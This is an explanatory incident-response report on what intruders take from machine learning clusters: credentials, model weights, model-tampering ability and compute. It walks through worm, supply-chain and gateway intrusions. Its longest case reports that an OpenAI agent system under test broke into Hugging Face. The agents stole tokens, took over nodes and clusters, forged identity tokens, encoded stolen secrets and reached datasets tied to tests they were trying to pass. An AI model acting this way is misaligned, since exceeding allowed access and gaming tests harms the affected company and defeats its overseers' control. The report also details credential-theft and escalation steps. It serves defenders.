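# What attackers gain from compromised machine learning clusters: credentials, model weights and compute

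## How training and serving clusters work, and what an intruder can take

A machine learning cluster is a group of linked computers used to build or run AI models. A training cluster computes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. Training can start from scratch or continue from an existing model with new data, which is called fine-tuning. A serving cluster loads a finished model and uses it to answer requests. Both usually depend on GPUs, chips that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once.

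An intruder who can run programs on a training or serving cluster can gain four things: the credentials stored there, copies of the models, the ability to change models that other people will run, and computing capacity. A credential, also called a secret, is a key, token, password or certificate that lets its holder act as a person or a program. Credentials deserve attention first because an intruder can use them to get from one machine into systems that have no flaws of their own.

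### Nodes, schedulers and containers

Each computer in a cluster is called a node, and a GPU node is one with GPUs. Few organisations can afford a GPU node for every researcher, so people take turns, which a program called a job scheduler arranges. Slurm is a common example. According to SchedMD's *Quick Start User Guide*, it allocates nodes to users for a period of time, starts and monitors their jobs, and queues the jobs still waiting. A job can have a node to itself or share it with other people's jobs.

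Many serving clusters and some training clusters instead run on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. A container bundles a program with the files it needs and gives it its own file system and its own share of processor and memory. Each virtual machine runs its own operating system, but the containers on a node share one, so they are less isolated from each other than virtual machines are, according to Kubernetes' *Overview*. An intruder who escapes from one container and takes control of the node can usually reach the other containers on it. Kubernetes groups containers into pods, decides which node each pod runs on and restarts containers that fail. It also stores the passwords, access tokens and login keys that programs in the containers use.

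### How a program proves who it is

A training job runs without anyone there to type a password, so it needs its own identity to read its data. In Kubernetes that identity is a service account, which belongs to a program and carries its own permissions. Every pod gets one. If nobody chooses an account for a pod, Kubernetes assigns a default account. It also places that account's credentials inside the pod, even if the program doesn't need them, unless an administrator switches this off. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, the default account has very few permissions at first. But if an administrator gives it more to get one program working, every other pod that uses the account gets them too.

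Cloud providers have a similar mechanism called a role, a set of permissions that a person, program or machine can take on for a while. A rented machine with a role gets the matching credentials from the instance metadata service, an address inside the cloud that programs on the machine can query. Unless someone has restricted access to the service, any program on the machine can get the credentials, including one run by an intruder. On Amazon's cloud, AWS, the credentials are temporary, and new ones become available at least five minutes before the old ones expire, according to the guide *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*.

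A thief can use a stolen long-lived key until someone revokes it, whereas a short-lived token expires by itself. AWS lets customers set the token's lifetime at anything from a few minutes to several hours. Expiry limits a thief who copies a token and leaves, but not an intruder who stays on the machine, because the machine keeps supplying fresh tokens to whatever runs there.

Older Kubernetes installations are less secure because versions before 1.22 gave pods tokens that never expired, and versions before 1.24 automatically created a permanent token for every service account. Administrators can still create permanent tokens manually, although the Kubernetes project advises against it.

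### One model, from dataset to gateway

Suppose a company wants a model that answers its customers' questions, and decides to fine-tune an open one.

The company first gathers its training data. It keeps its old support conversations in a bucket, a storage area in the cloud, and adds a dataset from Hugging Face, whose public site hosts more than 1.5 million datasets and 2 million models. A data-processing program cleans both and writes the result back to the bucket. The program needs a cloud role or a stored key to access the bucket, and also an access token for Hugging Face if the dataset there is private.

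To start training, a researcher authenticates to the cluster and submits a job, which the scheduler then starts on some GPU nodes. The job runs under its own identity or with keys that the researcher gave it. It uses one credential to read the cleaned data from the bucket, and another to download the starting model from Hugging Face if that model is private or restricted. Many teams also have their jobs report progress to an outside tracking service, which requires another key.

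The training job regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, so that a crash does not lose days of work. It saves checkpoints to a shared disk or a storage bucket, so it needs permission to write there as well as read. By the end of training there may be dozens of checkpoints, several nearly as good as the final model.

The company then uploads the resulting model artefacts to a model registry, the store from which serving systems fetch models by name and version. The artefacts include the weights, the configuration, the tokenizer (the file that governs how text becomes numbers) and sometimes code for loading the model. The uploading program must prove to the registry that it has permission to write. On Hugging Face it uses a user access token, which comes in three kinds. A read token gives access to everything its owner can read, including private models. A write token also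 allows changes to everything its owner can change. A fine-grained token covers only the resources its owner picks, and Hugging Face's *User access tokens* recommends only this kind for production use. Anyone who finds a write token that was made for one training job and left on the node can alter every model its owner can alter.

Alauda's *Model Storage* describes a registry that records a model's details and location while the files stay in a bucket or on a disk. An attacker could therefore change what the company serves by altering either the registry entry or the file, and different credentials may protect each.

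On the serving cluster, a small program fetches the model before the model server starts. In KServe, open-source serving software for Kubernetes, this program, the storage initializer, can download from major cloud providers' storage buckets, Hugging Face or an ordinary web address. If the company uses a registry, a connector from the Model Registry project first uses the model's name and version to look up its location.

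The initializer must also authenticate to the model store. For Amazon S3 buckets, KServe's *Deploy InferenceService with a saved model on S3* describes using either a cloud role tied to the pod's service account, which KServe recommends, or a cloud user's stored keys. For a private model on Hugging Face, the example in KServe's *Deploy InferenceService with model from Hugging Face Hub* stores the access token in the serving cluster as a Kubernetes secret. In one setup, described in AWS's *Deploy models from local NVMe storage using kubectl*, the node keeps a full copy of the model weights on its own disk to avoid downloading them again.

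The store uses the initializer's credential to check that the initializer may have the file, but none of this checking confirms that the file is the one that came out of training.

Finally, the company's applications send their requests through an AI gateway, a service that forwards requests to several model providers and holds the keys for them. The gateway can send requests to the company's own model as well as to outside providers' commercial models. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, connects to more than 100 providers. Each application or person authenticates to the gateway with a virtual key that has a budget and a rate limit, and the gateway authenticates to the provider with the real key. This limits the damage if a virtual key leaks from one application, but it also puts all the provider keys in one place.

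### Why these machines hold so much

The modest training job in this example may carry credentials for the bucket, Hugging Face, the checkpoint store, the registry and the tracking service, in addition to the service account and the machine's cloud role. An ordinary web server might need one password for one database. Machine learning jobs need more credentials because they fetch data and models from many places and send results to several more.

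They also run unfamiliar code by design. Researchers write code and run it piece by piece in documents called notebooks, and automated pipelines run whatever the latest version of a script contains. New programs arrive all day, so a strange one is less alarming than it would be on a payroll server. Ray, a framework that spreads Python programs over many machines, does not differentiate between "a tuning experiment, a rootkit install, or an S3 bucket inspection", according to its documentation page *Security*. (A rootkit is software that hides an intruder's presence.) Ray also does not try to isolate jobs on the same cluster from one another, so its developers tell users to put workloads that need separation on separate clusters and to control access from outside. Since version 2.52.0, Ray has offered token authentication as an extra barrier, but not as a substitute for a closed network.

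GPUs are too expensive to leave idle, so several teams run jobs on the same nodes and often use the same disks. An intruder who breaks in through one team's poorly secured notebook can therefore reach another team's keys and checkpoints.

### The four gains

Credentials attract almost every kind of intruder, from thieves who sell access to spies who want to move on to a more interesting system.

Competitors and governments may want copies of models to get the result of an expensive training run without paying for it. There is plenty of evidence that spies take valuable technical files from company systems, though most of it concerns files other than model weights. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes one case in which intruders with links to a Chinese state-sponsored group collected source code and went undetected for at least 18 months, and another in which an Iran-linked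 group removed nearly a terabyte of proprietary data. The weights of many models take up less than a terabyte, so such groups are clearly able to copy files of that size.

The ability to change a model is useful to an attacker who is targeting its users, such as a saboteur who wants the model to give bad answers on one subject.

Criminals who want money quickly target computing capacity, usually for cryptomining, which uses computing power to earn cryptocurrency. Stolen credentials can also give them indirect use of computing capacity, as in LLMjacking, where a thief uses the credentials to run commercial language models at the victim's expense.

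An intruder who compromises one machine can gain several of these. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that July by an autonomous system of AI agents. The attackers used a malicious dataset to run code on a single data-processing worker, took control of the node it ran on, collected cloud and cluster credentials there, and used them to reach several internal clusters over one weekend. They also got into some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with public models. Microsoft investigated three other break-ins in 2026 and likewise found intruders using AI infrastructure to reach keys, data and computing power.

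### The usual ways in

An exposed management interface is a control page for a cluster, notebook or workflow tool that strangers can open from the internet. On an exposed Ray cluster, this access is enough to run any program. A vulnerable gateway has a software flaw that lets an outsider run commands where the provider keys are kept. A poisoned software package is a trusted package to which an attacker has added malicious code, so that victims install the code themselves. A malicious dataset or model file contains or triggers code that runs when a machine loads or processes the file.

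It is uncertain how common each route is. Google Cloud attributed 44.5% of intrusions into its customers' systems in the second half of 2025 to flaws in third-party software, 27.2% to weak or absent credentials, 21% to misconfiguration and 4.9% to exposed interfaces. The same publication also includes figures from incident responders who worked across all the major clouds and online business services. In their cases, intruders got in through identity problems, such as stolen credentials and deceived staff, 83% of the time and through software flaws 2% of the time. The samples differ and neither isolates machine learning systems, so neither gives responders good reason to rule out a route.

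Poisoned packages have hit AI developers repeatedly in 2026. In March, Singapore's national supercomputing centre warned its users about two malicious versions of LiteLLM that stole login keys and cloud credentials (NSCC, *Security Alert*). In October, another malicious version of LiteLLM stole credentials, which Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) analysed for Microsoft in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*. In November, attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework within about half an hour, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*.

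The October case began with a long-lived key that LiteLLM's developers had accidentally published in May. They noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that an attacker used the key to get into the project's internal tools, found a token there that controlled its code repositories, and released the poisoned package. The package was available for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was already testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

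## Listing the secrets on a machine learning host

Thieves can test stolen credentials within hours, as the attacker behind one of the poisoned LiteLLM packages did, so a responder's first job is to list every credential the intruder could have read on the compromised machine. The list should include credentials that nobody is known to have read, because reading a file or a program's settings often leaves no trace, and intruders' tools collect everything they can reach in one pass.

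For each credential, the responder should note where it was found, which program uses it, what it gives access to and when it expires. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also recommends giving every token an owning team and deciding in advance who can revoke it. The list should identify each secret by name or by its last few characters, because an attacker could steal a list that contained the secrets themselves.

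### PCPJack, a worm that collects credentials

SentinelOne's *PCPJack* describes a worm (a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine) that the security company's researchers found on 28 April 2026. It attacks exposed installations of Docker (a program for building and running containers), Kubernetes, Ray and other software, as well as websites whose software has known flaws. On each machine it takes configuration files, settings that look like secrets, SSH keys (which open remote logins), Kubernetes service account tokens, cryptocurrency wallets, and cloud credentials from the metadata service. It also searches the history of code repositories for secrets that developers have since deleted.

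The worm uses some of these credentials to spread. With a Kubernetes token, it lists the cluster's pods and tries to collect credentials from each. If the token doesn't allow it to run commands in the pods, it requests the stored secrets directly from Kubernetes, which can still work because reading secrets is a separate permission. On an exposed Ray cluster, it submits a job the same way a researcher would.

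Most intruders of this type install a cryptominer, but PCPJack doesn't. It also removes the tools of a rival group, TeamPCP, including its miners, so a defender who watches only for high processor use would miss it. SentinelOne thinks the operator wants the credentials for spam, fraud, extortion or resale. A second set of tools on the attacker's server searches for keys to more than 30 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and two products that store other secrets, HashiCorp Vault and 1Password.

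### What a running program can reach

The inventory starts with the process environment, a set of named values that a program receives at launch. Developers put keys there to keep them out of the code and because many libraries read them from the environment. Anyone who takes over the program can read those keys, and an intruder with full control of the node can read the environment of every program on it.

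An intruder can sometimes list a machine's secrets from inside a single container. Microsoft (2026) describes a break-in to an installation of Kestra, a tool that runs automated workflows. The Kestra container had access to the Docker socket, through which programs give Docker instructions. The intruders used the socket to read the environments of the other containers on the machine.

Security writers disagree about whether to put secrets in environment variables. Morag (2025), in *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk*, recommends supplying them that way when a container starts. *Docker under Siege* (2025) advises against it, and Microsoft recommends keeping provider keys in a managed secret store instead. Morag mainly wants to keep secrets out of container images. Environment variables set at start-up do that, but they don't protect secrets from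 someone inside the running program. A secret store doesn't fully solve this either, since the program must still fetch the key to use it, but it can record who fetched what and makes keys easier to replace.

The responder should next check configuration files, including .env files, where developers store environment variables as plain text. The responder should also check the history of any code repository on the host, because deleting a key from the current version leaves it in the older ones. A more recent place to look is the configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (GitGuardian, 2026) reports 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files published on GitHub, of which 2,117 worked. GitGuardian, which sells secret-scanning software, partly blames setup guides that tell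 users to put keys in these files.

Command-line tools for cloud providers, code hosts and Hugging Face often save login credentials in the user's home directory. According to Aikido's *huggingface-hub is vulnerable to Information Disclosure* (2026), versions 0.10.0 to 1.15.0 of Hugging Face's client often left its token files readable by every user of the machine. On a shared node, an intruder who controlled one researcher's account could then take another researcher's token. SSH private keys are usually in home directories too, near files that name the machines they give access to. The responder should therefore check the home directory of everyone who has used the host.

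The service account token that Kubernetes places in each pod is easy to overlook because nobody put it there by hand. The responder should note which account each pod uses and whether the pod's program ever needs to contact Kubernetes.

The machine's cloud identity may not appear in any file. The PCPJack worm obtains AWS credentials through the older version of the metadata service. The newer version, IMDSv2, requires a program to request a session token first. Requiring IMDSv2 blocks the worm's method, but an intruder who can run any program on the machine can usually request the token and then the credentials, so the list should include the machine's cloud identity even when IMDSv2 is required.

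### Gateway databases and the LiteLLM intrusion

An AI gateway may keep its most valuable credentials in a database on another machine. In the LiteLLM case that Microsoft published in August 2026, the intruders used one stolen line of text to get from the gateway to its database.

Microsoft thinks the attackers entered through known flaws in a gateway exposed to the internet. They ran commands as the gateway and read its process environment, from which they took the model-provider keys, the master key that controls the gateway, and the database connection string, which contains the database's address, user name and password. Their script had three ways to send these out, in case the network blocked one.

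The intruders then installed more malware and prepared the machine for cryptomining. Next, they logged in to the database with the connection string and copied records from two tables. One table listed the models the gateway could use, and its records could include the outside providers' keys. The other held the virtual keys that the gateway had issued to people and applications. The intruders also added their own SSH key to a service account, so replacing every key the gateway held would not have ended their access.

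The earliest useful sign was that the gateway had started command shells and Python scripts, which it doesn't need for forwarding requests.

A responder who finds a connection string should therefore also list every secret that the string's database user can read. Microsoft recommends limiting that user's permissions and putting the database on a private network. A private network keeps out a thief who tries the connection string from elsewhere, but not one who connects from the gateway, as these intruders did.

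In another of Microsoft's cases, intruders altered RAGFlow, a system that answers questions using an organisation's documents. The altered program sent the intruders a copy of each new provider key that someone entered, and the change could survive a restart. Anyone who replaced the stolen keys before finding the change would have given the intruders the new ones too.

### Copies in notebooks, logs, images and published files

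A notebook saves a program's output along with its code. If a researcher printed a key to check it, the key may still be in the file even after they delete the line that printed it.

Logs can collect secrets in the same way. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) examined public AI apps on three sites, including Hugging Face. The researchers' software flagged 936 apps whose developers had stored secrets as the site recommended, but whose code seemed to write them to logs that anyone could read. The researchers checked 500 by hand and confirmed 94 leaks. Many of the others logged only the first few characters of a key, or logged it only after an error. If the sample is typical, about 176 of the 936 apps had a real leak.

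Container images can also contain secrets. According to Morag, developers often copy a whole project folder into an image and accidentally include its .env file. Anyone who can download that image, or an image built on top of it, can then read the secrets. Gu and colleagues found a Hugging Face token belonging to the hosting company Replicate in one of its official apps and in the images of 76 other apps.

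The responder should also check what people have uploaded from the host, because a model or dataset folder can include a notebook, cache or backup that contains a key. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey traced 63 working Hugging Face tokens to owners who had accidentally published them in their own datasets.

A machine can hold several copies of the same secret, so it is worth looking for more after finding one. GitGuardian analysed data that a worm had stolen from thousands of machines and found each working secret in about eight places on the same machine. The copies matter because each can show who else could read the secret, and a program may fail if someone replaces the secret in only one place.

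### The main types of credential

The lifetimes below are typical ones. Settings vary, so the responder should check each credential with the service that issued it.

| Credential | Why it is there | How long it lasts | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud access key | Reads training data, saves checkpoints | Usually until someone revokes it | A role that supplies short-lived credentials |
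| Kubernetes service account token | Kubernetes adds it by default | Expires and renews in current versions; some older or manually created tokens are permanent | No token, if the program never contacts Kubernetes |
| Hugging Face token | Downloads private models, uploads results | Usually until someone revokes it | A fine-grained token for one repository |
| Experiment-tracking key | Reports a training job's progress | Usually until someone revokes it | A key for one project, or local logs that another machine uploads |
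| Model-provider key | Sends requests to hosted models | Usually until someone revokes it | A virtual key with a budget |
| Database password | Stores conversations, settings or results | Until someone changes it | A temporary login from a secret store or cloud identity |
| SSH private key | Lets people and scripts log in to other nodes | Until the other machines stop accepting it | A certificate that expires within hours |
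| Source-code or package-publishing token | Downloads private code, releases software | From hours to indefinitely | A token that the build system issues for one job |

Most of the replacements limit either how long a credential works or what it gives access to. GitGuardian goes further and recommends giving each program a verifiable identity, which it exchanges for short-lived access when it needs a service. SPIFFE, an open standard, describes one way to do this. But GitGuardian also notes that teams have often copied the old key into several repositories, build systems and container images, and they put off replacing it because they don't know what will break.

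Services can be slow to change too. Hugging Face still offers broad read and write tokens, although it said in 2024 that it planned to retire them soon, according to SecurityWeek. It announced the plan after an intrusion into the secrets that users had stored with their apps.

### How many AI credentials leak

GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in code published on GitHub in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. About 113,000 of them were keys for the Chinese model provider DeepSeek.

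Such counts depend heavily on what a scanner treats as a secret. In *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026) scanned 52,895 widely used images from Docker Hub, a public store of container images. TruffleHog, a popular scanner, flagged 76.9% of the images, but 99.7% of the hits the researchers labelled by hand were not credentials.

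GitGuardian filters out many false alarms, and its totals have changed as the filter has improved. It originally counted 23.8 million leaked secrets of all kinds for 2024, a figure quoted in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026). It has since reprocessed its older data. Its latest report gives 28.65 million for 2025, a reported increase of 34%, which implies about 21.4 million for 2024, a tenth fewer than the original count.

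Researchers can get firmer numbers by testing each credential with the service that issued it. Ayrey, who works for the company behind TruffleHog, used the same scanner as Kapelinski and colleagues but counted only credentials that worked. He scanned roughly 815,000 public datasets on Hugging Face, and the scan finished cleanly on about 670,000 of them. He found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets, including 11,496 keys for AI providers and 787 Hugging Face tokens, 237 of them with write access. Most of the credentials had first leaked elsewhere, and the datasets' creators had collected them along with public code and web pages. The total therefore reflects the habits of people who post code online more than those of people who publish datasets.

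The *Exposure Report*, published in November 2025 by the cloud security company Wiz, examined private AI companies on the Forbes AI 50 list, excluding the few without a presence on GitHub. Wiz found verified leaks at 65% of them. It searched logs, deleted copies of repositories and employees' personal accounts as well as the companies' main pages. One leaked Hugging Face token gave access to about 1,000 private models. The 65% figure counts each affected company once, whether it leaked one minor key or access to all of those models.

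Two other scans covered finished software. Gu and colleagues found 3,418 different hard-coded tokens in 4,846 of 972,546 public apps, or about 0.5%. Morag found exposed keys in 10,456 images uploaded to Docker Hub in November 2025, and almost 4,000 of the keys were for AI services.

Leaked keys can keep working for years. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. Warning the owners helps somewhat. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) found 1,748 working keys on public web pages, and about half were gone within two weeks of a campaign to notify the owners. But removing a key from a page doesn't disable it. Morag found that about a quarter of developers removed an exposed secret within a day or two, usually without revoking it.

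None of these scans covers private clusters, so they miss process environments, service account tokens, metadata credentials and gateway databases. They also can't show that a criminal found or used a particular key. Several come from companies that sell protection against leaks, which is a reason to check their methods closely but not to dismiss the keys they tested.

GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal code repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. The internal repositories may not be typical, since organisations that let GitGuardian scan their code may differ from others.

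The closest evidence comes from Shai-Hulud 2, a worm that spread through JavaScript packages in late 2025. GitGuardian analysed the data the worm stole from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, or nearly five per machine. At least 3,760 still worked when GitGuardian tested them. About 5% of the machines held more than 100 secrets each. Most of the machines were automated build systems and the rest were personal workstations, so the figures are only a rough guide to what a GPU node might hold.

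A responder who scans a compromised host should not ignore the secrets the scanner fails to verify. For example, an outside service usually can't test a password for an internal database. GitGuardian estimates that organisations acting only on verified secrets miss 46% of the critical ones.

### An example with eight secrets

Suppose a company serves its customer-support model from a GPU host on AWS, and an intruder takes full control of that host. An incident responder finds eight secrets on it.

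| Secret | Where it is | Why it is there | Needed for serving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary credentials for a cloud role | Metadata service | The host downloads the model from a bucket | Yes, but only to read that bucket |
| Key for requests from the gateway | Process environment | The model server uses it to reject requests from anyone else | Yes |
| Database password | Configuration file | The server saves customers' conversations | Yes, but only to add records |
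| Kubernetes service account token | The model server's pod | Kubernetes added it by default | No |
| Outside model provider's key | Process environment | Applications used it before the company had a gateway | No |
| Hugging Face write token | An engineer's home directory | The engineer once uploaded a model from this host | No |
| Experiment-tracking key | .env file in the container image | The team reused its training image | No |
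| SSH private key | An administrator's home directory | The administrator logged in to other nodes from here | No |

The host needs only three of the eight secrets, but the responder has to treat all eight as stolen. The company must replace those three to keep the service running. It can check what else uses the other five and then revoke them without giving this host new ones. For example, the experiment-tracking key came from a shared image, so current training jobs may depend on it. For the Kubernetes token, the responder can turn off the default setting that mounts it in the pod and then delete the pod, which also invalidates the token in current versions of Kubernetes.

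If the company had made this list before the break-in and removed the secrets the host didn't need, the intruder would have found three secrets and couldn't have used any of them to change a model.

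## Working out how far each stolen credential reaches

To judge which stolen credentials matter most, a responder needs to know each one's reach, which is everything its holder can read, change or spend, directly or by obtaining further credentials. In the example above, the gateway's request key lets a thief send questions to one model server, while the Hugging Face write token lets them change every model its owner can change.

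### Following one credential to the next

For each credential, the responder asks what its holder can read, write, spend and issue. Spending includes renting machines and paying for requests to commercial models. Issuing means creating new credentials, such as an access token or an account for another user.

Responders should judge a stolen credential's reach by the permissions that the issuing service has on record, not by what the program normally does. A training job may only read one folder in a bucket, but its role may allow it to read every bucket the company has. Kubernetes lets any identity list its own permissions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used this feature to learn what their stolen identities could do, and responders can use it too.

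Anything the credential can read may contain more credentials. The responder adds those to the list, asks the same four questions about each, and repeats the process until no new ones turn up. Some will belong to other organisations or give access to systems that nobody connects with machine learning. Old credentials are worth following up too. GitGuardian's researchers got into 44 active Kubernetes clusters with leaked secrets, 30% of which had been exposed for more than two years, according to McDaniel (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 Kubernetes Security Risks Explained*.

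The result is a graph with an arrow from each credential to every system it opens, and from each system to every credential an intruder could find or create there. A credential's reach is everything an intruder can get to from it by following the arrows. Unlike a list, the graph also shows when two credentials lead to the same system, in which case revoking only one would leave the system open.

The most dangerous points on the graph are those where an intruder can create new credentials. One is a signing key, which a service uses to sign the identity tokens it issues. Other services accept any token with a valid signature, so a thief with the key can make tokens for any identity. Revoking those tokens individually does not help, because the thief can make more until the service replaces the key.

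An administrator role is dangerous for the same reason, since its holder can usually add accounts and create keys. Some narrower permissions are nearly as dangerous. In Kubernetes, someone who can create pods without restriction can start one with access to a node's whole disk and use it to take over the node and the identities of everything running on it.

Build systems are easier to overlook. A build system tests and packages new code, and often publishes it using credentials the system holds. Anyone who can change the code it runs can usually read those credentials, so write access to a code repository may be enough to release software in the company's name.

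### From one worker to most of Hugging Face's clusters

In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent system under test followed such a graph for several steps. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs what the system did, and the company's interactive replay gives a total of 17,613 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, in about 6,280 groups.

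Delinea, which sells software for managing credentials, gives the fullest account of the stolen ones in *Every credential was a read* (2026). The agents first uploaded a dataset whose configuration named files on the data-processing worker's disk. The worker returned the contents of those files, including its process environment, which contained AWS keys and a database password that never expired. The agents got these before running any code at Hugging Face, then used a second flaw to run programs inside the worker's pod.

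On 11 July at 10:10 UTC, the attackers read the service account token that Kubernetes had placed in the pod. They also took the credentials of the node's cloud role from the metadata service. Hugging Face's software had blocked earlier attempts to make the worker fetch the metadata service's address, because it checked web addresses against an approved list. But programs running inside the pod could contact the service directly.

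The agents used the role's credentials to log in to the cluster as the node. They then asked Kubernetes for new tokens belonging to a storage driver, a program that connects pods to disks. The tokens lasted 24 hours, and the driver could create pods anywhere in the cluster. At 19:53 the agents created a pod with access to the node's disk, took full control of the node, and then spread across eleven nodes, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Six minutes later they logged in to an internal database with the password from the worker's environment.

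Between 20:23 and 21:32 the agents read secrets stored in the cluster, including a single object that held 136 keys. Two of these gave them much wider access. One was a key for the company's private network, which the agents used to connect their own machines 181 times over the campaign. The other was the credential for an internal connector, which Hugging Face had reused across many clusters and given full administrator rights. At 22:43 the agents became administrators of two clusters within one second, and they reached most of the others the same way.

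They also found a signing key and used it to make valid identity tokens, but investigators saw them use these tokens only to read private datasets that the agents themselves had created. On 12 July they got into the company's source code using the permissions of an app connected to GitHub. The app could change code and propose changes for review, and noze reports that they opened one proposal to probe the build system. Rules on what the build system may run stopped them from taking it over.

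Delinea divides the attack into twelve steps and counts ten as reads. That count is too broad, because it includes running code in the worker and logging in with stolen keys. Only four steps were plainly reads: the worker's environment, the service account token, the metadata service and the stored secrets. Those four supplied the credentials for the logins that followed, so a responder who ranks every write permission above every read permission will misrank some credentials.

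### What the agents could reach and what they used

Hugging Face found no tampering with public models and no unauthorised changes to code. Its published packages and container images matched their expected hashes (short fingerprints that change if a file changes). The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets related to the tests they were trying to pass, according to the company's summary, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reprints.

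*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that, besides the five datasets, the agents got into an internal database, production clusters and a small number of code repositories. They had permission to change some of that code, but no altered package was released.

Early estimates of reach tend to be too low. On 16 July Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to "several credentials", and eleven days later it said that a single object had contained 136. An outside investigation published in September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, found that the agents had also searched the company's Slack, a workplace chat service. Chat belongs on the graph because people sometimes send each other passwords there.

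The number of actions the agents took is a poor measure of the damage. Fortune (2026) reports that most of their attempts failed, and Delinea counts only 271 actions, or 1.5% of the total, in the phases that moved through Hugging Face's internal systems. A first automated scan of the captured traffic found only about a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had encoded the rest. A responder who relied on that scan would have left most of the stolen secrets in use.

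Some permissions did limit the agents. Hugging Face's systems refused 84 operations against stores of credentials and cluster keys. The main database behind its website accepted connections only from approved addresses over a private link, and the agents never got in. The node's role did not allow them to change anything in the cloud account. They made every destructive cloud request as a dry run, which on AWS checks permissions without carrying out the change, so the refusals are good evidence that a more destructive intruder with the same role would also have failed.

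To see which stolen credentials an intruder used, a responder needs logs from the services that accepted them. The security company Elastic has matched the stages of this intrusion to such records. Kubernetes' audit log can show requests for new service account tokens, checks of an identity's own permissions, reads of stored secrets and the creation of pods with access to a node's disk. AWS's log can show an identity being used from an unfamiliar address. Tokens made with a stolen signing key are harder to spot because they are as valid as real ones. A lack of suspicious records also proves little if the logs cover only some of the systems the credential opens.

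Hugging Face ended up replacing credentials even on clusters that the agents had never accessed.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM's users

Attackers can also move from one organisation to another. In March 2026, seven months before the poisoned release described earlier, attackers reached LiteLLM through another company's security scanner.

The scanner was Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. Many projects run it in their build systems, where it can often read the same secrets as the programs that publish releases. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* traces the attack to late February, when someone stole one of Trivy's access tokens. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials, but not all at once. It later wrote that the attackers "may have been privy to refreshed tokens".

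TeamPCP is the criminal group whose tools PCPJack removes from infected machines. On 19 March, it used credentials that still worked to replace 76 of the 77 releases of Trivy's add-on for GitHub's build system with malicious versions. These stole secrets and then ran the usual scan, so users saw nothing wrong.

LiteLLM used Trivy without specifying which version to download. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company, give two more reasons in *Security Townhall Updates* why this did it so much harm. Every step of the build shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases. Trivy only needed to inspect the code, but it could also read the credentials for PyPI, the public index most people use to install Python packages.

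The attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.82.7, at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. Its code ran when someone started the gateway. Thirteen minutes later they released 1.82.8, whose code ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one unrelated to LiteLLM.

Both versions of the malware looked for more than 50 kinds of secret, including SSH keys, cloud credentials and keys for model providers. They used any AWS credentials they found to request the contents of Amazon's secret store, and any Kubernetes token to try to read every secret in the cluster and install a backdoor on every node. A victim who listed only the secrets on the affected machine would have missed those the malware could fetch from elsewhere.

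Trend Micro says the packages were available for about three hours. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes, but advises anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check whether they received a bad version. The longer window is safer for responders to use, since checking a few extra machines takes little effort. People who used LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because it specified exact versions of the packages it needed.

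A mistake by the attackers cut the campaign short. Their malware started so many processes that machines crashed, which led a researcher to find it on the day of release. The researcher had not chosen to install LiteLLM, which came with another tool. An organisation can therefore be exposed to such an attack without knowing that it uses the package.

LiteLLM was one of several targets. Within a day of taking over Trivy's add-on, TeamPCP used stolen tokens to spread a worm through JavaScript packages, infecting 28 in under a minute. The group also published malicious container images and took over a second security scanner. According to Notebookcheck, it later collected credentials through a malicious extension that a GitHub employee had installed, and used them to copy about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories.

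### What shortens a credential's reach

The basic remedy is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the permissions it needs. For machine learning, this starts with a separate identity for each job, so that a data-cleaning job cannot publish models. But a separate identity does not help much if it has too many permissions. Hugging Face's storage driver had its own identity and could still create pods across the whole cluster. Separate identities also do little once an intruder controls a node, because the intruder can take the identity of every job on it.

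Forgotten copies of short-lived tokens soon stop working, but short lifetimes do little against an intruder who stays on the machine and keeps requesting new tokens. At Hugging Face, the agents went from reading the first service account token to administering other clusters in about twelve and a half hours, so a 24-hour token would have stayed valid throughout. If tokens had expired after 15 minutes, the agents would have had to renew them only about 50 times, which is trivial for an automated attacker.

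Old keys also remain after a move to short-lived tokens unless somebody removes them. Some companies forbid staff to create new long-lived keys, but *From a Leaked Pipeline Credential to Bulk Data* (Stevens, 2026) points out that keys made before the ban still work.

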